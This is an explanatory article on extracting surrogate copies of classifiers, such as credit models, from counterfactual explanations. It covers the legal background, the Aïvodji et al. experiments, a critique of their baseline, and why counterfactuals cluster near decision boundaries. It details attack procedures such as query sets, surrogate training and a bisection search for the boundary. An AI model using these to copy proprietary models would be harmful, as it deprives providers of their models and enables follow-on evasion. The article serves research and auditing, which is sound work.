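# Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations and the Bias Caused by Closeness to the Decision Boundary

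## What counterfactual explanations and model extraction are

A bank rejects a loan application from someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have made the loan if they earned £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation. It identifies a change to the applicant's data that would have changed the decision, but doesn't describe how the bank's model works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, and used these two figures as their example. Each explanation also reveals a little about the model, and someone who collects enough of them can train a copy, which researchers call model extraction.

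An ordinary reason such as "poor credit history" is less useful to a refused applicant than a counterfactual explanation. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that it does not tell the applicant what to do next. The feature that counted most against them may be impossible to change, or changing it might not have been enough to reverse the decision.

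### The classifier and the counterfactual

The bank's model is a binary classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes. It takes a list of numbers $x$, the features of one applicant, and returns a probability $m(x)$. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) sets the label to 1 (loan) if $m(x)$ is at least 0.5 and to 0 (no loan) otherwise. The inputs with a probability of exactly 0.5 make up the decision boundary. With $d$ features, the boundary is a surface of $d-1$ dimensions, so with two features it is a line or a curve.

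Suppose the bank looks only at yearly income $I$ and existing debt $D$, both in thousands of pounds, and uses a logistic regression:

$$m(I,D)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=0.1\,I-0.2\,D-2.5.$$

The probability is 0.5 where $z=0$, so the boundary is the straight line $I=25+2D$. An applicant who earns 30 and owes 10 has $z=-1.5$ and a probability of about 0.18, so the bank refuses. If the same applicant earned 45 and still owed 10, $z$ would be 0 and the label would switch.

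Plenty of other changes would also have secured the loan, so the bank needs a rule for choosing among them. Dissanayake and Dutta write the choice as a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{w}\; c(x,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{label}(w)\neq\text{label}(x).$$

Here $w$ is a candidate input and $c$ measures the size of the change from $x$ to $w$, usually as a distance. The solution depends heavily on which distance is used. Under the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the nearest point with the other label is an income of 33 and a debt of 4. Under the Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes feature by feature, the nearest such point keeps income the same and cuts the debt to 2.5. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies across people. If that figure is 12 for income and 3 for debt, a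 rise of £15,000 in income counts as 1.25 and a debt repayment of £7,500 counts as 2.5, so the explanation is again "£45,000".

The closest counterfactual is the one at the smallest distance from the original input under the stated measure. Software that generates counterfactuals often finds only an approximate solution, though usually one near the decision boundary. It may also return several counterfactuals at once. Mothilal and colleagues built DiCE to produce a varied set, so that a loan applicant who cannot raise their income might still be able to pay down debt.

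Providers also differ in whom they give counterfactuals to. One-sided counterfactuals go only to people who received an unfavourable decision, while two-sided counterfactuals go to everyone. With two-sided counterfactuals, a successful loan applicant might learn how far their income could have fallen before the bank refused. Dissanayake and Dutta expect one-sided counterfactuals to be more common because people who get a loan rarely ask why.

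### Why providers give counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation to help the person who receives it understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would bring a different result. The £45,000 statement can do all three. An applicant who actually earns £46,000 can tell that the bank's records are wrong and contest the decision. One who does earn £30,000 can judge whether to apply again after a pay rise, provided the bank has not changed its model by then. Neither has to understand the model. Even the small neural network Wachter and colleagues trained for one demonstration had 941 weights, and no lay reader could make sense of a list of them.

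Their argument was partly legal, because they read the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, as containing no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. They therefore wanted organisations to offer counterfactuals unconditionally, on request, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, which in present terms means two-sided counterfactuals. They also thought counterfactuals were less likely to reveal trade secrets than full disclosure of a model's logic, as long as there were reasonable limits on the number a provider had to give.

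That condition matters because two of the same paper's proposals would increase the number of counterfactuals in circulation. It recommends giving each person a diverse set of counterfactuals, and it suggests "auditing APIs", interfaces through which individuals or outside auditors could request explanations automatically. The experiments on model extraction are the main evidence on how many counterfactuals are too many.

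The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has since read the law more generously than Wachter and colleagues did. The case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this was a trade secret. The information it did give CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. A court in Vienna, asked to enforce CK's right to an explanation, referred the question of what that right required to the Court of Justice.

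The Court ruled in February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step in the computation satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. For profiling of this sort, the Court added, the Viennese judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is in substance a counterfactual explanation. The wording is permissive, so a provider may have other ways to comply.

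The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the individual may see. It also held that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever a business secret was at stake. A lender in the EU therefore cannot use trade secrecy as a general reason to refuse explanations. The case concerned one customer's explanation, so the Court did not consider what someone could learn by collecting many of them.

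### Copying a model through its answers

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) describe model extraction as an attempt to learn a close approximation of a model using only black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading the answers without seeing inside the model. The model being copied is the target model, each input sent to it is a query, and the copy trained on the answers is the surrogate model.

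The difficulty of extracting a model depends on what the provider returns. The bank's model above has three unknown numbers: 0.1, −0.2 and −2.5. If the bank reported exact probabilities, anyone could convert each one into its value of $z$ and obtain a linear equation in the three unknowns. Three queries would normally be enough to solve for them, and a logistic regression with $d$ features would normally take $d+1$. Tramèr and colleagues tested such attacks on models they had trained themselves on commercial services. On Amazon's service, 1,485 queries produced a copy of a model trained on US census records that agreed with the original on every input they tried. When a service returned only labels, they needed many more queries, up to 100 times as many for some kinds of model.

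When a provider returns a label and a counterfactual but no probability, the user still gets a second labelled point, chosen to be close to the query but on the other side of the decision boundary. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) was the first study of extraction from such answers and obtained faithful copies with few queries. The field has grown since but is still small. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a systematic review of attacks that exploit explanations, includes 13 studies of model extraction, six of which use counterfactuals.

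A person's query budget is the number of queries they can make. Money is one constraint. Tramèr and colleagues report that in 2016 Google set a minimum price of 50 US cents per 1,000 queries for models whose owners charged for access. At that price, the 1,485 queries above would have cost less than a dollar. For a credit model, the tighter limit may be that each query is a formal application from a real person. Studies of extraction therefore compare methods by how good a copy they produce for a given number of queries. A method that needs fewer queries is also harder for a provider to stop by watching for heavy use.

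### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish three goals for a surrogate model in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the correct answer, for instance about whether an applicant would repay. Fidelity is the share in which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. Functional equivalence means that the surrogate and target give the same output for every possible input.

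Fidelity is the usual yardstick in work on counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues and Dissanayake and Dutta both compute it over a reference set $R$ of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Fid}(s)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\mathbb{1}\big[s(x)=t(x)\big].$$

Here $t(x)$ is the target's label for $x$ and $s(x)$ is the surrogate's. The bracket is 1 if the labels agree and 0 otherwise, and $|R|$ is the number of inputs in $R$.

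Suppose the bank's model is right about the first eight of ten applicants and wrong about the last two, so its accuracy is 0.8. One surrogate agrees with the model on everyone except the eighth applicant. Its fidelity is 0.9, but its accuracy is 0.7, because it repeats the model's two errors and adds a third. Another surrogate is right about all ten applicants. Its accuracy is 1.0, but its fidelity is only 0.8, because it disagrees with the model on the last two. As Jagielski and colleagues note, the goals of accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the target model is imperfect.

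The result also depends on who is in the reference set. A surrogate may match the target on every typical applicant and still classify someone with a very high income and heavy debts differently. Tramèr and colleagues therefore measured agreement twice, once on data resembling the training data and once on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space.

A functionally equivalent copy has a fidelity of 1 on any reference set, but it need not have the same internal weights as the target. In a standard neural network, you can double a neuron's bias and incoming weights and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output. An attacker therefore cannot tell from queries alone which version the provider has. In the worst case, even functional equivalence can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that return zero except in one tiny region, which an attacker can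 find only by trying inputs. If four features matter and each can take 256 values, the search takes about four billion queries. Achieving functional equivalence therefore depends on assumptions about what sort of model the target is.

### Motives for copying a model

Most of the security literature starts with theft as the motive. Training a model costs money, and collecting the data and finding a working design can cost more. A customer who pays per prediction may find it cheaper to extract the model once and then use the copy for free, which deprives the provider of fees it was counting on to recover its training costs. Someone with this motive mainly wants accurate predictions, and would be happy with a copy that avoids the original's mistakes.

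Jagielski and colleagues use the term "reconnaissance" for extraction that prepares for a further attack. A spammer or fraudster with a copy of the filter can test inputs in private until one gets through. Others may use a copy to work out whose records were in the training data, since many such attacks succeed more often when the attacker can inspect a model's internals. These uses require fidelity, because an input that fools the copy is useful only if it also fools the target.

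Auditors want to know how a model behaves when its owner will not or cannot tell them. *XAudit* (2022), a theoretical study of auditing with explanations, examines how an outsider can test whether a model is sensitive to a given feature, and finds that counterfactuals are extremely helpful for this when the classifier is linear. In the two-feature bank example, the closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance moved the applicant from (30, 10) to (33, 4). The changes, +3 in income and −6 in debt, are in the same ratio as the model's hidden weights, 0.1 and −0.2. If the weight on debt were zero, the counterfactual would not have changed debt, so an auditor can tell from the change that the model uses debt.

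A handful of explanations reveals less about more complicated models. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades. For the black students in their sample, the counterfactuals changed the student's race as well as the test score, which was evidence that the predictions depended on race. But they warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part, and that a few individual explanations cannot replace statistical evidence about a whole population. A faithful surrogate would let an auditor run as many test cases as such evidence requires. The surrogate needs to reproduce the target's errors because the purpose of the audit is to find them.

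Applicants could also use a copy of the model. Dissanayake and Dutta describe a person who wants to know their chances before giving an institution any personal data, or who can make only a few attempts because, for example, applying for a credit card can lower their credit score. If earlier applicants pooled the decisions and counterfactuals they had received, this person could train a surrogate on them, enter their own income and debts, and apply only if it predicted approval.

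## Training a surrogate on queries and their counterfactuals

In the simplest extraction method, Aïvodji and colleagues send a set of inputs to the target model, collect a label and a counterfactual for each one, and train a new classifier on all of this data. A group of loan applicants could put together the data this requires. Later studies still use the method as a baseline.

### Forerunners

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) had already shown that a model can be copied with few queries if it returns gradient explanations, which tell the user how fast the model's output changes as each feature changes. For the two-feature bank model, the gradient at an income of 30 and a debt of 10 is about 0.0149 for income and −0.0298 for debt. The probability at that point is 0.182, and dividing both numbers by 0.182 × 0.818 gives the model's hidden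 weights, 0.1 and −0.2. The probability then fixes the constant, −2.5, so a single query reveals the whole model. Larger models take more queries, but Milli and colleagues still needed only 10 gradient queries to copy a small image-recognition network to 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients.

Mothilal and colleagues trained a 1-nearest-neighbour model on counterfactuals to estimate how much a person could work out about a classifier from DiCE's examples, not to copy the classifier. The model stood in for the person and gave each new input the label of the closest known example. The known examples were one original input and at most ten counterfactuals. On US census data, with four counterfactuals, the model had an F1 score of 0.44 at predicting which nearby inputs would get the other label. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. LIME,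 which explains a decision by fitting a linear model to 5,000 sampled points around it, scored 0.19.

The stand-in model describes the decision boundary only around one person. To copy the whole target model, Aïvodji and colleagues pooled the counterfactuals of hundreds of people.

### The procedure

The attacker starts with an attack set, a collection of inputs in the format the target model accepts. These may be real or invented records, depending on what the attacker knows about the people the model was built for. The attacker sends some or all of them as queries, and for each query $x$ the provider returns the label $t(x)$ and a counterfactual $c(x)$.

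Both go into a single training set. If $Q$ is the set of queries, the training set is

$$T=\{(x,\,t(x)) : x\in Q\}\;\cup\;\{(c(x),\,t(c(x))) : x\in Q\}.$$

Suppose an attacker sends the bank two queries and gets a counterfactual for each. The training set then has four rows, with money in thousands of pounds:

| Row | Income | Debt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 30 | 10 | refuse |
| Counterfactual of A | 33 | 4 | lend |
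| Query B | 60 | 10 | lend |
| Counterfactual of B | 57 | 16.1 | refuse |

Finally, the attacker trains a neural network on these rows in the usual way. Aïvodji and colleagues used binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for two classes. If the surrogate gives a row a probability $p$ of being in class 1, the loss for that row is $-\log p$ when its label is 1 and $-\log(1-p)$ when its label is 0. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss plus a penalty on large weights.

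The loss does not distinguish counterfactuals from ordinary queries. An input that the target model barely accepts gets the label 1, just like one it accepts with near certainty. This means any standard training software will work, but it also causes the bias that *DualCF* (2022) describes, a misplaced surrogate boundary.

No query depends on the answer to an earlier one, so the attacker can send them all in one batch or spread them over several accounts. An attacker who already has old decisions and their counterfactuals can skip the querying. The attacker trains the surrogate offline and can repeat the training with different networks as often as time and computing power allow.

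### Why the classes balance

A set of ordinary queries often contains far more of one label than the other. If the bank refuses 760 applicants out of 1,000, a surrogate trained on their labels alone can reach 76% agreement on its training data by refusing everyone. Aïvodji and colleagues point out that counterfactuals remove this imbalance. Each refused applicant comes with a counterfactual labelled "lend", and each successful one with a counterfactual labelled "refuse". The counterfactuals therefore add 760 rows to the 240 labelled "lend" and 240 rows to the 760 labelled "refuse", giving 1,000 of each. The two classes end up equal whatever the original split.

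The argument assumes two-sided counterfactuals, and exactly one per query. With one-sided counterfactuals, the successful applicants add nothing, and the pool has 760 refusals and 1,000 loans. A provider that returns several counterfactuals per query also upsets the balance. If $n_0$ queries get the label 0 and $n_1$ get the label 1, and each query brings $k$ counterfactuals, the pool contains

$$n_0+k\,n_1\ \text{ rows of class 0}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n_1+k\,n_0\ \text{ rows of class 1}.$$

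The two classes are equal in size for every split of the queries only when $k=1$. With five counterfactuals per query, the bank's pool would have 1,960 refusals and 4,040 loans, so loans, which were rare among the queries, would make up about two-thirds of the training set.

The one-sided case is probably more common in practice. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) and *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) later compared the method directly with others using one-sided counterfactuals, and the method's fidelity ranged from under 40% to over 90%.

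### The experiments

Aïvodji and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. Adult Income has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS has 7,214 records of criminal offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. Default Credit has 29,986 records of Taiwanese credit card users, and the task is to predict whether they will miss their payments.

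For each dataset, 67% of the records were used to train the target model, 16.5% were kept as an attack pool, and the remaining 16.5% were used to measure the surrogate's fidelity and accuracy. The target models were small neural networks, although the paper's text and its table of architectures give different numbers of layers. Their accuracy on the test records was 84.7% on Adult, 66.3% on COMPAS and 80.7% on Default Credit.

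DiCE generated the counterfactuals. The target model placed one 33-year-old woman in the Adult data in the lower income class, and DiCE returned a version of her with a doctorate, a capital gain of $33,703 and a working week one hour shorter. The attacker would add this counterfactual to the surrogate's training set with the label "over $50,000".

In the first three scenarios, the provider returned one counterfactual per query, and the attacker knew less about the population in each successive scenario. The attacker made 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 queries. For the known-distribution case, Aïvodji and colleagues drew 10 random samples of queries for each number of queries. They report averages over 10 extraction attacks throughout.

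With a known data distribution, the queries were real records from the attack pool. This assumption is generous to the attacker, because an attacker targeting a real lender would need several hundred complete applications from people like its customers. With a partially known distribution, the attacker knew only how common each value of each feature was by itself (the marginals), which published statistics might supply. The attacker then drew each feature separately, which ignored the links between features and could produce a teenager with a doctorate. With an unknown distribution, the attacker drew every feature uniformly from its range, so a 95-hour working week was as likely as a 40-hour one. Aïvodji and colleagues ran the last two scenarios only on Adult.

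The table gives fidelity in per cent for an attacker who did not know the target's architecture, when the counterfactual generator made no use of the training data:

| Dataset and queries | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, real records | 89.0 | 92.2 | 93.4 | 94.9 |
| COMPAS, real records | 89.1 | 90.1 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
| Default Credit, real records | 96.9 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
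| Adult, marginals only | 86.2 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Adult, uniform | 81.6 | 83.4 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

With real records and 1,000 queries, fidelity was about 94% on Adult, 93% on COMPAS and 98% on Default Credit across all the variants. The surrogates were about as accurate as the targets. Most of the gain in fidelity came from the early queries. On Adult, the first 100 brought fidelity to 89%, and the next 900 added six percentage points.

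An attacker who knew only the marginals lost little fidelity. At 1,000 queries, fidelity on Adult was still about 93%, which suggests that an attacker can copy the model closely without any individual records. Uniform queries reached only 84 to 86% at the same budget. The test records described real people in every scenario, so a surrogate trained on uniform queries had to classify a population that its training data barely resembled. Going from 500 to 1,000 queries hardly helped, so a larger budget may not make up for unrepresentative queries.

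### More counterfactuals, and knowledge of the architecture

In the fourth scenario, the attacker again had real records, but the provider returned three, five or seven diverse counterfactuals for each query. Fidelity on Adult rose with the number of counterfactuals returned. Aïvodji and colleagues see a conflict between the interests of users, who benefit from several options, and those of the provider.

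However, the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. With seven counterfactuals per query, 1,000 queries produce 8,000 labelled rows instead of the 2,000 produced with one. Some of the improvement may come from having four times as much training data. A control would need the same number of near-identical counterfactuals. For a provider that limits queries, the distinction matters little, because the attacker gets the extra rows without making more queries.

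The fifth scenario varied the counterfactuals themselves. DiCE has one weight that rewards closeness to the query (0.5 by default) and another that rewards variety among the counterfactuals (1 by default). Aïvodji and colleagues fixed the budget at 1,000 queries with five counterfactuals each, and raised the weights in steps to as much as 3. Higher weights tended to give surrogates of higher fidelity. This fits the idea that counterfactuals are more informative when they are both near the query and spread out, but a provider could not easily turn it into a rule, because closeness and variety conflict. Mothilal and colleagues had found that diverse sets lie further from the original input on average.

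Knowing the target's architecture brought no clear benefit in any scenario. An attacker who knew it trained one network of the same design, while an attacker who did not tried five other designs and kept the network with the highest fidelity. On Adult, with 1,000 real records, fidelity was 94.2 to 94.8% when the architecture was known and 94.7 to 94.9% when it was not. Choosing the best of five attempts may explain the second attacker's slight apparent advantage.

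This evidence is limited because all the candidate networks were of the same general kind as the target, with two to four hidden layers and the same activation functions. The experiments did not test larger mismatches, such as using a neural network to copy a decision tree. Whether the counterfactual generator used the target's training data also made little difference, apart from a small advantage to the attacker at 500 queries or fewer when the provider returned several counterfactuals.

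### The comparison with label-only extraction

To measure how much the counterfactuals contributed to its high fidelity, Aïvodji and colleagues compared the method with ordinary extraction, in which the provider returns only labels. They gave this baseline every record in the attack pool, which on Adult meant 8,059 labels. The baseline reached 81.28% fidelity, well below the 89% from 100 queries with counterfactuals, so taken at face value, each of those queries was worth more than 80 labels.

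The baseline's accuracy gives reason to doubt this. It was 76.06%, and according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, 76.07% of the people in the data earned $50,000 or less, so a surrogate that put everyone in the lower income class would have scored almost the same. The figures are also close for Default Credit, where the baseline's accuracy was 77.86% and the larger class makes up 77.88% of the data, according to OpenML, a public repository of datasets. In the version of COMPAS that Mothilal and colleagues used, the larger class was about 55%.

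| Dataset | Labels | Baseline fidelity (%) | Baseline accuracy (%) | Larger class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8,059 | 81.28 | 76.06 | 76.07 |
| Default Credit | 4,948 | 88.52 | 77.86 | 77.88 |
| COMPAS | 1,192 | 71.42 or 85.04 | 61.09 or 64.95 | about 55 |

On Adult and Default Credit, the baseline has identical scores whether or not the attacker knew the architecture. This also suggests that the surrogates give the same answer to everyone, because networks of different designs otherwise rarely agree to the second decimal place. However, Aïvodji and colleagues may have run the baseline once and entered the result twice. On COMPAS, the two scores differ.

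On Adult and Default Credit, the baseline had probably learned to give the more common answer to everyone, or nearly everyone, though the paper does not report its individual predictions. The baseline was certainly weak on Adult. The University of Toronto page lists the error rates of some early algorithms on the same task, and 1R, which uses a single feature, was right about 80% of the time. 1R learned from true labels and from more records, but the baseline's 8,059 labels from a target with 84.7% accuracy should still have been enough to beat a constant answer.

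If this is right, part of the counterfactuals' advantage may come from class balance, because a surrogate cannot do well on a balanced training set by always giving the same answer. But an attacker with only labels can also balance the classes by repeating examples from the smaller one, as Mothilal and colleagues did when they trained their own models. Aïvodji and colleagues do not report a baseline with balanced classes, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the advantage comes from balance and how much from the information that counterfactuals give about the boundary.

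On Adult, the baseline's 81.28% fidelity is probably just the share of people whom the target model placed in the lower class. If so, this also weakens Aïvodji and colleagues' finding that an attacker using uniform queries, with no knowledge of the distribution, beat a baseline with eight times as many labels. With 100 uniform queries, the surrogate's fidelity was about 82%, hardly better than a constant answer, and with 1,000 it was at most 4.5 points better. The findings for the other scenarios still hold. The best surrogate trained on real records and counterfactuals disagreed with the target on about five people in 100, compared with nearly 19 for a surrogate with 81.28% fidelity.

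The comparison is fairest on COMPAS, because the classes are fairly even and the baseline did clearly better than a constant answer. The stronger of the two COMPAS baselines reached 85.04% fidelity with 1,192 labels. The counterfactual method reached 92 to 93% with 500 queries, which gave it 1,000 labelled rows. So counterfactuals probably do add something beyond class balance and extra rows. It is harder to say how much, since using a different network changed the baseline's fidelity by almost 14 points on the same labels, and a better-tuned one might have closed some of the gap.

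Oksuz and colleagues say the baseline should be the same attacker, with the same background knowledge and number of queries, but without the explanation. Any difference in fidelity between the two is then due to the explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues instead gave the baseline more queries, which would have strengthened their result if the baseline had been well trained.

In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attack that uses two other types of explanation, LIME and SHAP, which rate how much each feature influenced a decision. Using these ratings to choose which features to change worked no better than choosing at random. LIME also reveals cut-off values for each feature, and using these raised fidelity by up to 41 percentage points. But the cut-offs came from the data distribution, not the target model, and attackers could compute equally useful ones from their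 own records. An attack that used no explanations beat the original by 7 points on targets with continuous features.

Magara and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, which, unlike what they tested, depend on the target model. But an attacker can find points near the boundary without counterfactuals. Given one input that the bank accepts and one that it refuses, the attacker can query the point halfway between them, keep the half that contains the change in decision, and repeat. Ten queries shrink the gap about a thousandfold. If a counterfactual were no more useful than any other point near the boundary, it would save the attacker roughly ten queries. That saving is valuable when each query is a loan application, but much less so when queries cost a fraction of a cent.

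In *RECAST*, Zhao and colleagues found that their own counterfactual-based method had the largest advantage over a model trained on labels alone when queries were scarce. The label-only model caught up as the number of labelled queries grew.

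## Why counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary

A generator that looks for the smallest change to a query is looking for a point on the decision boundary. If a counterfactual were well inside the other class, moving it slightly towards the query would bring it closer without changing its class, so it could not be the closest one. This holds for any distance measure under which a point gets closer as it moves straight towards the query, including the Euclidean and Manhattan distances. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves it for linear classifiers under every norm.

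A probability of exactly 0.5 counts as an acceptance, so a refused applicant's closest counterfactual can lie on the boundary, but a successful applicant has no closest counterfactual because for every refused point there is another slightly closer. Otto and colleagues solve this problem by counting the boundary as part of both classes, which they describe as the usual practice.

### The confidence threshold

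Take a target model that is a logistic regression on two features:

$$m(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=3x_1+4x_2-10.$$

The model's boundary is the line $3x_1+4x_2=10$. Its weights $\theta=(3,4)$ have Euclidean length $\lVert\theta\rVert=\sqrt{9+16}=5$. A query at $(0,0)$ has $z=-10$, so the model rejects it. The query's Euclidean distance to the boundary is $|z|/\lVert\theta\rVert=10/5=2.0$. The closest counterfactual is $(1.2,\,1.6)$ under the Euclidean distance and $(0,\,2.5)$ under the Manhattan distance, which changes only the feature with the larger weight. Both points are on the boundary.

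Many generators demand more than a bare change of label. They accept a counterfactual only if the model gives its class a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the confidence threshold. For a logistic model this condition is easy to rewrite:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}\ge\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad z\ge\log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The points that just satisfy it form a second line, parallel to the boundary. As Otto and colleagues note, a different threshold changes only the constant in a linear classifier, so the problem is still one of finding the nearest point on a line. Since $z$ rises by $\lVert\theta\rVert$ for each unit of distance at right angles to the boundary, the gap between the two lines is

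$$\text{distance past the boundary}=\frac{\log\big(\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

With a threshold of 0.9, the numerator is $\log 9\approx 2.20$, so the counterfactual lies about 0.44 past the boundary. For the query $(0,0)$, which is 2.0 short of the boundary, the counterfactual is about $(1.46,\,1.95)$.

| Threshold | Distance past the boundary | Counterfactual of (0, 0) |
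|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | (1.20, 1.60) |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | (1.25, 1.66) |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | (1.30, 1.74) |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | (1.37, 1.82) |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | (1.46, 1.95) |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | (1.75, 2.34) |

The provider would need a threshold of about 0.99995 to place the counterfactual as far from the boundary as the query is, but on the opposite side.

The example is favourable to the claim that counterfactuals are close, because the model is almost certain about the query. If the model gives the query a probability $q$ of being in the other class, the query is $\log((1-q)/q)/\lVert\theta\rVert$ from the boundary. Dividing one distance by the other removes the weights:

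$$\frac{\text{counterfactual's distance}}{\text{query's distance}}=\frac{\log\big(\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}{\log\big((1-q)/q\big)}.$$

The counterfactual is closer to the boundary than the query only when the query's probability of refusal is higher than the probability of approval that the threshold requires for the counterfactual. The earlier bank model gave the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 an 18% chance of approval, and so an 82% chance of refusal. That applicant is about £6,700 from the boundary, and at a threshold of 0.9 the counterfactual would have to be about £9,800 past it.

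Some software replaces the strict threshold with a compromise. It chooses a target value $s$ for $z$ and minimises the squared miss plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the query. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives the exact solution for a linear score, which moves the query along the weight vector:

$$x'=x+\frac{s-z(x)}{\lambda+\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta.$$

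With $s=\log 9$ and $\lambda=1$, the running example gives about $(1.41,\,1.88)$, which has a probability of 0.85 and lies 0.35 past the boundary. With $\lambda=10$, the point has a probability of only 0.22, so it is not a counterfactual, and the software would have to lower $\lambda$ and try again. The distance penalty thus pulls the result back towards the boundary even when the target value lies well beyond it.

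*Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident a small neural network was about the counterfactuals of two common generators: the gradient-based method of Wachter and colleagues, and GrowingSpheres, which searches ever larger spheres around the query. The tests used two synthetic and two real datasets. The average probability was between 0.50 and 0.59 in seven of the eight combinations of generator and dataset, and 0.77 in the other. The sample was only ten queries per dataset, but the averages are about what one would expect from generators that stop soon after the label changes.

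Abeyrathna and colleagues regard this closeness to the boundary as a fault, because a lender may want more than 52% confidence before approving anyone, and because a small error can undo the change in label. When they added slight noise to the counterfactuals, between 51% and 97% of the noisy copies kept the new label, depending on the dataset and generator. Their method uses a different kind of classifier and lets the user choose the target probability. With a target of 0.85, at least 92% of the noisy copies kept the new label. Raising the target from 0.50 to 0.85 increased the average distance from the query by 22% on one synthetic dataset and 39% on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. The distance fell on a dataset of breast cancer patients, but there the search had returned points with an average probability of 0.88 for a target of 0.50.

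### Overconfident networks

Wang, Qian and Miao argue in *DualCF* that raising the threshold does little to move a neural network's counterfactuals away from the boundary, because training makes neural networks overconfident.

Wang and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy loss makes the predicted probability climb steeply just past the boundary and then flatten out, so a point with a probability of 0.9 can be very close to one with a probability of 0.5. A training point on the correct side of the boundary still adds to the loss unless the model gives its correct class a probability of 1. Training therefore keeps pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1, even for points near the boundary. In a network trained on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, the probability contours plotted after 25, 50, 75 and 100 rounds crowded closer together as training went on.

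The distance formula gives the same result for a logistic model. Multiplying all the numbers in $z=3x_1+4x_2-10$ by ten does not move the boundary but raises $\lVert\theta\rVert$ from 5 to 50. The counterfactual is then 0.044 past the boundary at a threshold of 0.9 and 0.008 past it at a threshold of 0.6. These two distances differ by less than 2% of the query's distance from the boundary.

Training does not always push the weights up like this. Doubling the weights lowers the loss on a correctly classified point with $|z|=2$ from 0.13 to 0.02, but raises the loss on a misclassified point with the same $|z|$ from 2.13 to 4.02. Many mistakes on the training data therefore tend to keep the weights smaller and the predictions less confident, as does a penalty on large weights. The argument is probably strongest for large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, and weaker for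 tasks such as predicting reoffending, where the target model of Aïvodji and colleagues classified only 66% of people correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of the threshold by generating counterfactuals at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on two synthetic datasets, two credit datasets and one of Boston house prices. They trained a surrogate for each threshold and compared its labels with the target's. Fidelity differed only slightly between thresholds on all five datasets, which they took as confirmation that the counterfactuals had stayed near the boundary.

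This evidence is indirect, because they measured the surrogate's fidelity and not the counterfactuals' distance to the boundary. They trained their surrogates on pairs, each made up of a counterfactual and its counterfactual on the other side of the boundary. A higher threshold moves both members of a pair away from the boundary by similar amounts, so the boundary stays roughly midway between them. Fidelity could therefore have held steady even if the counterfactuals had moved far from the boundary. Their plots for the two synthetic datasets are more direct evidence and show counterfactuals near the boundary, but both datasets have only two features.

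### The line from query to counterfactual

In the bank example, the counterfactual revealed the ratio of the model's weights because the line from the query to the counterfactual met the boundary at a right angle. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that, under the Euclidean distance, the line from a query to its closest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle, including a curved one.

The proof uses a ball centered at the query $x$ whose surface passes through the closest counterfactual $w$. No point of the boundary can lie inside the ball, because any such point would be closer to $x$ than $w$ is. The boundary therefore touches the ball at $w$ without entering it.

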